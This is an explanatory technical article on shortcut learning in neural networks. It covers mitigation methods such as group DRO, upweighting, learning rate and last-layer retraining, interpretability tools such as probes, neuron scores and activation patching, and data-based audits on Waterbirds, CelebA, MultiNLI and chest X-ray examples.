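Strong regularisation had the opposite effect when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the labelled group with the highest loss. Training keeps a weight for each group, increases it when the group's loss is high, and scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. If waterbirds on land have a high loss, those 56 images can influence training more than the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

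The next table gives worst-group test accuracy, including on MultiNLI. For that dataset, the researchers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, for 20 passes by default or 3 with early stopping.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
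| CelebA | Default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Default | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With default regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it satisfies both the average-loss and worst-group objectives. Sagawa and colleagues describe the results on all three datasets this way, but their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. The two objectives may have led the network to different solutions there, even though both fit the training data.

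Under a strong penalty, the network cannot fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With group DRO, accuracy on the worst training group was 97.5% for Waterbirds and 93.4% for CelebA. The penalty also kept the generalisation gap small, so most of that accuracy carried over to new images. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.8% to 93.5%.

Small groups still generalised worse. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. When C is 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the rare group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6%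 to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with seven weight penalties, with λ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points, but given Bell and colleagues' doubts about MultiNLI, that gain may have little to do with the shortcut.

Group DRO requires someone to identify the shortcut and label every training example with its value, though the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9% with these substitute labels, compared with 86.7% with the true gender labels and 37.8% with standard training. But lipstick is closely related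 to gender, so the result still depended on knowing roughly what the shortcut was.

### Larger networks can memorise the exceptions

A simpler way to use group labels is upweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor so that every group has equal influence on the total. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this works in networks of different sizes.

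On CelebA, the researchers trained a 10-layer ResNet and varied its width, the number of features that each layer computes. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks fitted every training example and had a lower average test error, but they misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of inputs to a simple classifier that used features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a classifier with 90 inputs. Classifiers large enough to fit every training example had an error of at least 42.4%.

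A small network cannot memorise all the blond men in CelebA. Upweighting gives them a quarter of the total weight in the loss, so relying on gender produces a high loss, and the network does better by learning hair colour. A large network can use gender for most people and memorise the exceptions. The loss on those exceptions is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a large factor makes little difference. For a linear model that can fit all the data, gradient descent converges in direction to the same maximum-margin solution with or without upweighting.

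A large network could also use hair colour and memorise the examples that hair colour gets wrong. To study why it might not, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training examples with a q of 10%. The core feature was so noisy that even the best rule using it alone would misclassify about 16% of examples, while the shortcut feature had almost no noise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise about 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise about 480. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, so the preference for small weights favours the shortcut.

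When q was 50%, the shortcut no longer predicted the label, and a model that used it would have had to memorise 1,500 examples. The largest models then had the lowest worst-group error. They also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. Size was therefore harmful only in combination with a shortcut that had few exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in a linear version of the problem, a sufficiently large model can misclassify at least two-thirds of the worst group. The theorem requires q to be below 0.05%, a hundredth of its value in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. This is plausible for CelebA, where many hair-colour labels are wrong, but less so for Waterbirds.

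Without upweighting, using a small network does not prevent shortcut learning. With standard training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Varying λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 did not help a large classifier on Waterbirds either. With upweighting, a strong penalty greatly reduced the harm from making the network larger, because it limited memorising while the group weights preserved the exceptions' influence on training. On CelebA, a small network still performed best.

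Discarding data reduced worst-group error more than upweighting did. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on these examples had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained with upweighting on all the data had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. When the groups are the same size, gender no longer predicts hair colour, so using gender no longer reduces the number of examples the network has to memorise.

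### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates generally reduce reliance on shortcuts. They used three artificial datasets with ten classes each. In Colored MNIST, the label is a handwritten digit and the shortcut is its colour. In MNIST-CIFAR, the label is the object in a photograph and the shortcut is an accompanying digit. In Double MNIST, the label is the dimmer of two digits and the shortcut is the brighter one.

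The researchers trained ResNet18 on each dataset, varying one setting at a time, and tested it on examples where the shortcut was unrelated to the label. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each setting.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72–92% | 24–47% | 88–96% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 72–90% | 24–47% | 87–97% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 73–90% | 25–46% | 88–96% |
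| Batch size | 68–90% | 26–46% | 85–97% |

At the right strength, an ℓ2 penalty gave almost the same accuracy as a well-chosen learning rate. This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds result, but the penalties there were strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data, whereas Barsbey and colleagues generally trained until the network classified every training example correctly. A moderate penalty may discourage memorising the conflict group while the network still has to classify it correctly, which would favour the core feature. That explanation fits the results for upweighted networks, but neither team tested it directly.

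Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates work by making the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut, so that it makes very confident errors on the conflict group. In Colored MNIST, q is 2.5%, so there are 39 ordinary examples for every conflict example. In a simplified two-class case with this ratio, the conflict group supplies about 7% of the total slope when the margins are 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on the conflict group, and about 91% when they are 6 and −6. The effect resembles upweighting the conflict group, but it doesn't require group labels.

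Test accuracy closely followed the largest share of the loss that the conflict group reached during training, as this account predicts. But upweighting also gave the conflict group a large influence on Sagawa and colleagues' networks, and the larger networks still memorised that group. So something else must determine whether the network learns the core feature. Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates produce more equal margins. Barsbey and colleagues found evidence against this on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, where the average losses on ordinary and conflict examples were closer together with a small learning rate.

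The learning rate also changes the effect of model size. On Double MNIST, accuracy ranged from 85% to 96% for ResNet18 as the learning rate varied, and from 42% to 96% for the larger ResNet50. Comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could therefore be misleading.

### Dropout and data augmentation

Data augmentation creates altered copies of the training examples, for instance by rotating an image. One form, Cutout, deletes a random region of the image. The usual argument for dropout and Cutout, given in *MixMo* (2021), is that they force a network to use several features instead of depending on one.

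The evidence for dropout is limited. The MultiNLI experiments trained BERT with dropout, and worst-group accuracy was still only 65.7%. Dropout was therefore not enough, but we can't tell whether it helped because there was no comparison without it. The ResNet50 experiments used neither dropout nor augmentation.

An experiment on small networks casts some doubt on the usual reasoning. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 units on three parity tasks at once, then estimated how many separate features each network represented. Increasing the dropout rate reduced that number by up to 50%, with less effect in larger networks. The paper suggests that a network needs copies of a feature in several units in case dropout switches some off, which leaves less room for other features. None of the tasks had a shortcut, so the experiment does not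 show whether a network would drop the core feature or the shortcut.

Augmentation can break a shortcut if it changes the cue while leaving the label correct. Moving the stars and moons to random positions would make location useless as a cue, but rotating a Waterbirds image leaves the water in the picture. Cutout may remove some of the water, but the network can still recognise the rest, just as Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from any of dozens of regions in an X-ray.

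Mixup blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion. If q is 5%, about 90% of random pairs contain no conflict example. In those pairs, the shortcut blends in the same proportion as the label and predicts it as well as before, so ordinary mixup adds little penalty for using the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) proposes a mixup-inspired method for text classifiers that is designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

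### Pretrained networks

Pretraining can make a core feature easier to use, because the network has already learned to recognise many objects or words. On Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues found that a network without pretraining was less influenced by the bird than a pretrained one. It also learned a different shortcut from the class imbalance: 77% of the training images show landbirds, and early in training it classified every image as a landbird. With only 4,795 images, it had little opportunity to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of bird.

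Pretraining did not prevent shortcut learning in Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 and BERT models, and newer image networks have the same problem. Barsbey and colleagues pretrained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and then trained it on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was between 41% and 48%, depending on the learning rate. They describe gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of Sagawa and colleagues' arrangement, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

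The same kind of network can also rely much more on some shortcuts than on others. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers trained on natural images relied strongly on backgrounds but only weakly on watermarks. When both cues were present, accuracy on images that broke the correlations was between the results for each cue alone. The transformers seem to have relied partly on the watermark instead of the background, so the number of shortcuts in a dataset does not reliably predict how badly a network will fail.

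Large language models can classify text through in-context learning, in which a user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the text to classify. The model's weights don't change, so weight penalties and early stopping don't apply at this stage. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys the shortcuts that language models use in this setting. It cites work by Li and colleagues in which reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on others. If that is common, testing only for the corrected shortcut would overstate the improvement.

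## Why is it hard to tell from the inside which feature a network uses?

In a linear model with named inputs, a reader can work out how much each input contributes from its weight and the size of its values. In the ridge regression example with λ at 1, the shortcut had the smaller weight but contributed more to the score because its values were three times as large.

When inputs are correlated, a model's weights can mislead a reader about which features it uses, even if the score is just a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the first input is the evidence from a bird's shape plus the brightness of the photograph, and the second is the brightness alone. The best score is the first input minus the second, which leaves only the evidence from shape. The second input has a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the first input's weight, yet the score does not depend on brightness because the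 two brightness contributions cancel.

A network that classifies photographs receives only pixels and learns to build features such as "background" or "bird" from them during training. It usually spreads each feature over many units and combines features nonlinearly, so the effect of one unit depends on the values of the others. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. The usual explanation, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, is that the data contain more features than a layer has units, so the network stores features as overlapping combinations of units. Not everyone accepts this explanation.

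A tiny invented network shows what this does to the weights. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on the shortcut, and c be +1 or −1 depending on the core feature. The last hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = s + c

h₂ = s − c

For example, two hidden units might compute h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c, where s is the shortcut feature and c is the core feature. If the final layer adds them, the output is 2s, which depends only on the shortcut. But both units respond to both features, so neither can be identified as the shortcut unit. The core feature can also still be recovered from the hidden units, since h₁ − h₂ = 2c.

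### Equal accuracy with different features

Looking inside one trained network may reveal little about another trained the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on a test set from the same distribution as the training data. The simplest case is an equation with more unknowns than it can determine. The ridge regression example was underspecified in this way when the shortcut always matched the label, because a model could fit the data perfectly with either feature alone.

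D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best possible classifier on the training distribution would use the shortcut. In those cases, all networks trained in the same way should have the same fault. To look for underspecification, they trained sets of networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They compared the networks on tests designed to expose particular shortcuts.

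D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times, then trained 20 networks from each copy to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The sentences contained enough information to decide, but a network could also guess from the typical gender of a profession. All 100 networks had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. For each network, the researchers measured how strongly it linked each profession to gender, and correlated this with the actual percentage of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the network's accuracy. Networks from the same pretrained copy tended to be similar, so a network trained from a public model may inherit its tendency to use certain features.

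McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread. They trained 100 networks on MultiNLI, all starting from the same pretrained BERT, and accuracy on ordinary held-out examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the networks on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A network that only checks whether the two sentences share the same words will get every such pair wrong.

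The weights of these networks do reflect the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, gradually turning one kind into the other requires passing through networks with higher loss. A developer with many trained copies might therefore discover that there are two kinds, but could not tell from the basins alone which kind uses syntax. The researchers knew which kind did from the test on sentences.

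D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in medical images when they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new type. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, though a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation. Nobody identified the cues responsible, so the results are evidence that the networks processed images differently but don't show that any of them used a particular shortcut.

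The random seed does not always affect which feature a network uses. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, every network ignored the same complex features. The seed probably matters more when neither feature is much easier to learn than the other. When it does matter, a developer who retrains a network needs to inspect it again, even if the data and settings are unchanged.

### Information that the output does not follow

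A network can contain the core feature and still misclassify the conflict group. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
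|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background always matched the bird in training, the network misclassified more than 60% of the worst group. With the background removed, it recognised 94% of the same kind of bird, almost as many as a network trained without the shortcut. Its final layer must therefore have given some weight to the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird contributes +2 and the background −3, the total of −1 gives the wrong answer even though the network has correctly recognised the bird.

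Worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than a shortcut learned from the training set. The network in the last row saw only grey backgrounds when it trained on Waterbirds, so it could not have learned there that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the standard dataset. Part of the low accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds, or from associations the network picked up in pretraining.

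If the information is already there, changing how the final layer weighs it may be enough. The final layer of a classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression and left the rest of the network unchanged. They fitted the new layer on validation examples, with every group cut to the same size so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They call the method deep feature reweighting, also known as last-layer retraining.

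| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets, although group DRO retrains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually helps. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer with an ℓ1 penalty, which can leave a model with only the shortcut when the data are biased. On balanced data, a weight on the shortcut adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the same penalty discourages use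 of the shortcut.

These networks were all pretrained, and ImageNet contains many birds, so the core feature might have survived from pretraining instead of being learned alongside the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The shortcut was a zero or a one in the top half. The core feature, in the bottom half, was a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Logistic regression on their activations could still identify the bottom half accurately for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% of training images, the regression worked well for all three.

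Shah and colleagues also used digits above cars and trucks, always with a perfect match. Their finding that networks ignore the complex feature therefore holds up in that case. In easier cases, a network's output may ignore a feature that its activations contain.

Theoretical work from 2026 raises doubts about how general this is. Under the conditions of LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, the core weights hardly grow, so a new final layer would have little core signal to use. However, their simulations with a larger q produced separate core and shortcut units, and they argue that this justifies last-layer retraining. Retraining would work by finding the core units and giving them more weight. The theory thus supports the method when there are a reasonable number of conflict examples and casts doubt on it when there are almost none. Pretraining may explain why the bird feature was still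 present in Waterbirds even with no conflict group.

A network's preference for one feature over another can also lie in layers before the last. Standard image networks tend to classify by texture instead of shape. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on pictures with the texture removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the share to 81.4%.

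This limits what a probe can show. A probe is a new classifier with its own weights, so its accuracy measures what someone could extract from the activations. Whether the original network uses that information depends on the original weights. A probe trained on the two-unit network would find the core feature with perfect accuracy by computing h₁ − h₂, although the network's output does not depend on that feature. Similarly, finding a shortcut in the activations does not show that the network uses it. The same limits apply to probes of language models.

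### Where in the network the shortcut sits

If the shortcut occupied one layer, a developer could inspect or retrain that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this with pairs of datasets that differed only in the shortcut. In the clean version, the shortcut did not predict the label. In the skewed version it nearly always did. They divided each network into an early part and a late part, and trained each part on one version or the other. Let E(early, late) be the resulting error on a clean test set. Their two measures for the early part are:

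encoding = E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, skewed)

forgetting = E(skewed, clean) − E(clean, clean)

Encoding is how much the error falls if the early layers learn from clean data while the later layers still learn from skewed data. It is high when the early layers supply a shortcut that the later layers use. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when the later layers learn from clean data but the early layers still learn from skewed data. It is high when the early layers no longer supply a good core feature.

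As an invented example, suppose the error is 5% for a fully clean network and 25% for a fully skewed one. If clean early layers with skewed late ones give 9%, encoding accounts for 16 points, or 80% of the 20-point increase. If skewed early layers with clean late ones give 7%, forgetting accounts for 2 points, or 10%. Moving the boundary between clean and skewed layers one block at a time shows how much each block adds to the error. The table gives the results for a pretrained ResNet18 divided into six blocks.

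| Block | Encoding, Waterbirds | Forgetting, Waterbirds | Encoding, CelebA | Forgetting, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the image) | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% | −0.2% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% | −3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% | 64.5% | 15.9% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% | 6.2% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the shortcut and deep layers mostly forgetting the core feature. The table clearly shows this order, but "shallow" is relative. On CelebA, almost two-thirds of the encoding happened in the fifth of six blocks. In a small vision transformer trained on photographs with a watermark, about 80% of it happened in the second and third blocks. The dataset and the architecture explained most of the variation in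 where encoding happened.

"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading name for what happens in the final layer. Training only that layer on clean data removed 67.0% of the extra error on Waterbirds. The core feature must therefore still have been available in the activations, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, but the final layer had given it too little weight. The 28.6% in the fifth block is closer to real forgetting, because training the final layer on clean data could not repair it.

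Adding up the effects of a network's separate parts can greatly overstate or understate the effect of the whole. In ResNet18 on the watermarked photographs, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding add up to about 144% of the damage, while their contributions to forgetting add up to only about 11%. A single skewed block among clean ones does little harm because the other blocks adapt to it.

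Tsoy and Konstantinov then changed the training settings of particular blocks to test whether their measures predicted which changes would reduce shortcut learning. A statistical model that included the measures explained 54% of the variation in results when they lowered the learning rate, but only 5% to 7% when they changed the weight decay, so knowing where the shortcut was gave almost no help in deciding where to apply a weight penalty. The measures also require a clean copy of the training data, and a developer who had one would normally train on it instead.

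### Units that respond to both features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked at individual units. Their neuron spurious score starts from a heat map of the image regions that matter most to a unit, and measures how much of the highlighted area falls on the shortcut. For unit i, averaged over N images, it is:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ |Bᵢⱼ ∩ Mⱼ| / |Bᵢⱼ|

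Here Bᵢⱼ is the area that the heat map highlights in image j, and Mⱼ is the area that the shortcut covers. If a heat map highlights 200 pixels and 150 of them are on the shortcut, the image contributes 0.75.

Le and colleagues applied the score to ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In the training set, 47% of the benign images contained a coloured calibration patch and none of the malignant ones did. They then added patches to malignant test images. ResNet18 correctly classified 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

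Scores for units just before the final layer ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units with high scores consistently responded to the patch, and units with low scores to the lesion. Units in between responded to one or the other depending on the image. When Le and colleagues disconnected the units with scores above 0.7, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 37% to 40%.

Two other methods did much better:

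| ResNet18 on ISIC | Worst-group accuracy | Average neuron spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37% | 0.40 |
| New last layer | 71% | 0.39 |
| Pruning connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Last-layer retraining set 80% of the final layer's weights to zero but left the average score almost the same. Le and colleagues infer that retraining works by changing how units combine, without removing the shortcut from the network. In the two-unit network, for example, changing the final layer from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ − h₂ switches the output from the shortcut to the core feature, while both units respond to the shortcut as much as before. Disconnecting h₂ instead would leave s + c, which is zero whenever the features conflict.

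Sharing can also limit what a new last layer achieves. In many image networks, the step before the last layer averages each feature over all positions in the image, which can mix evidence from the bird with evidence from the water. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) argues that last-layer retraining must then either keep a mixed feature, including the shortcut, or lose the core information in it. If h₁ were the only unit in the small network, no weight on it could separate s from c. The paper proposes replacing the averaging with an attention layer and retraining that layer along with the last one, so that the network can give some positions more weight before merging them.

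Le and colleagues found shared connections deeper in the network too. They searched for connections they could remove from ResNet18 without harming its performance on a training set that excluded benign images with a patch. The pruned network treated malignant lesions with and without a patch almost alike, so it had largely stopped using the patch as a cue. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, because some of the connections that carried information about the patch had also helped it recognise cancer.

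A low score does not show that a network ignores the shortcut. On ISIC, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had an average score of 0.23, yet it classified only 16% of the worst group correctly. Its heat maps were more spread out, which lowers the score whatever the network relies on. A heat map that highlighted pixels at random would score the fraction of the image that the shortcut covers, so an average of 0.45 on Waterbirds, where the background fills much of the picture, is hard to interpret. Someone also has to mark the shortcut in each image, so the score cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects or one without a location, such as overall sharpness.

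### Changing the activations

Disconnecting units is a simple causal intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the output. Activation patching is a more precise intervention that replaces some of the network's activations on one input with those from another. It can distinguish features the network uses from those that are merely present.

For an image with s = +1 and c = +1, the two-unit network has activations (2, 0) and output 2. Replacing only the shortcut part with that of an image where s = −1 changes the activations to (0, −2) and the output to −2. Replacing only the core part, so that c = −1, changes the activations to (0, 2) but leaves the output at 2. A probe would find both features equally well, but the intervention shows that only the shortcut affects the output.

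That conclusion assumes that the researcher can change one feature alone. Here the right combinations of units are known, but in a real network the researcher has to estimate them, and copying a single unit may not do what it seems to. For example, copying just h₁ from the image with s = −1 and c = +1 gives activations of (0, 0), which no real input to this network produces. The output of 0 then shows how the network behaves in an artificial state, and may be little evidence of how it handles images.

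A network may also detect the same feature in more than one place. If two units both detect water and the network uses the larger of their two outputs, switching off either one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use water. The single-block results for forgetting show a similar problem on a larger scale, although in that case the other blocks could adapt during training.

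Interventions also need a candidate feature and, usually, pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. With such pairs, a researcher can see whether the feature matters by comparing the network's outputs, without examining its internals. Patching can then help locate where in the network the feature takes effect.

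## Which tests on data show that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue can test this without looking inside the network. The easiest tests need only the classifier's predictions and a record of which examples contain the cue. Others need edited inputs, new data or further training.

### Accuracy by group

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and an auditor suspects that it relies on a marker that one of two hospitals puts on its scans. The auditor has 1,000 test scans, half of them with pneumonia. The marker appears on 450 of the scans with pneumonia and on 50 of those without. It therefore agrees with the label on 900 scans and conflicts with it on 100. The training data have the same mix, so q is 10%.

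| Test scans | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker agrees with the label | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Marker conflicts with the label | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 913 | 91.3% |

The overall accuracy looks good, but the network gets most of the conflict group wrong. Guessing would get about half of it right, so blurred images or faint signs of disease are unlikely to fully explain the errors. A tendency to answer "no pneumonia" could also lower the score, because half of the conflict group has pneumonia. The auditor should check the images with and without pneumonia separately. If the network gets about 20 of 50 right in each half, it is making errors in both directions, as expected if it relies on the marker.

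The 40% accuracy is imprecise because it was measured on only 100 conflict scans. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n examples is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about ±10 percentage points, or 30% to 50%. If the test set had only 20 conflict scans and the network got 8 right, the interval would be about ±21 points, or 19% to 61%. Even 61% is far below 97%, so the auditor could still conclude that accuracy differs between the groups, but the size of the difference would be uncertain. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 370 conflict scans.

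*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a classifier that did far worse on pneumothorax cases without a chest drain than its overall results suggested. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compares patients with the same label and reports that a classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with a drain, both in patients with the condition and in those without it. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a gap in accuracy, which could arise because some cases are harder to classify. A difference in difficulty would not normally raise the scores in both classes.

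A performance gap between groups can also come from differences in their mix of cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group. The test also requires a record of the cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records omit many properties of the image signal that affect performance.

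### Are the conflict scans simply harder?

To find out, the auditor can train a second network on data in which the marker does not predict the label, then test both networks on the same scans. Suppose the original training set had 10,000 scans, including 1,000 in the conflict group. Keeping those 1,000 and a suitable 1,000 of the others gives a balanced set in which each combination of marker and label is equally common. It is also only a fifth of the size, so the auditor trains a third network on 2,000 scans with the original mix. The results might be:

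| Training data | Accuracy, marker agrees | Accuracy, marker conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix, 10,000 scans | 97% | 40% |
| Balanced, 2,000 scans | 85% | 82% |
| Original mix, 2,000 scans | 95% | 34% |

The balanced network does almost as well on the conflict scans as on the rest, so those scans are at most slightly harder. The third network had as much training data as the balanced one but still fails on the conflict scans, so training set size does not explain the difference. If the balanced network had also scored 40% on the conflict scans and 97% elsewhere, difficulty would have been the better explanation.

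Both networks classify the same 100 conflict scans, so the auditor can compare them scan by scan. If only the balanced network is right on 46 scans and only the original network is right on 4, the balanced network's accuracy is 42 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about ±11 points.

This comparison does not prove that the network relies on the marker itself, because balancing the marker also balances everything else that differs between the hospitals, such as how they process images. The original network may rely on any of these differences.

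### Editing or swapping the cue

The auditor can test the marker itself by adding it to some scans and removing it from others, leaving everything else unchanged. The correct label stays the same, so a network that ignores the marker should give almost the same output. The auditor counts how many predictions change and checks whether they shift toward the class associated with the marker. A control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image shows how much the network reacts to any alteration. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between COVID-19 X-rays, then swapped random patches as a control.

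Cutting and pasting works for a small marker but not for a tube that crosses the chest. Researchers now often use image generators for such edits. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) tests classifiers by editing pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and rulers in photographs of skin. The researchers also checked the method on a known shortcut, using photographs of faces in which they had made smiling a cue for age. This is a sensible precaution, since an edit that fails to remove the cue could make a biased network look sound.

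*PRISM* (2025) reports a test that reversed the cue and the construct, so the classifier's task was to detect medical devices and disease was the possible shortcut. When the generator erased the devices from the X-rays, the classifier still reported them, probably because devices often accompany pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which was still visible. After the researchers retrained the classifier with edited images, it correctly reported that the devices were absent. However, it may also have learned to detect traces of the generator's editing.

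Generated edits are hard to interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a changed image may reflect the generator's model of realistic images, or flaws in the search for an edit, rather than the features the classifier uses. A generator might also alter the lungs while removing a chest drain.

A network can also pass the editing test while relying on the hospital, because the marker may be only one of many signs of where a scan comes from, as in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. If balanced training changes the predictions of the auditor's network a lot but editing the marker does not, the network probably recognises the hospital from other signs.

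### Shuffling one feature across examples

When the suspected cue is a separate value, such as a column in a table, the auditor can shuffle that column's values among the test examples without changing the labels or other columns. The cue keeps the same range of values but no longer predicts the label, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the network relied on it.

In the audit, shuffling the marker would make it agree with the label on about half of the scans. If the network's accuracy depended only on whether the marker agreed with the label, accuracy would fall to (97% + 40%)/2 = 68.5%. A much smaller drop would suggest that the original conflict scans were difficult for some other reason, or that the network was using another sign of the hospital.

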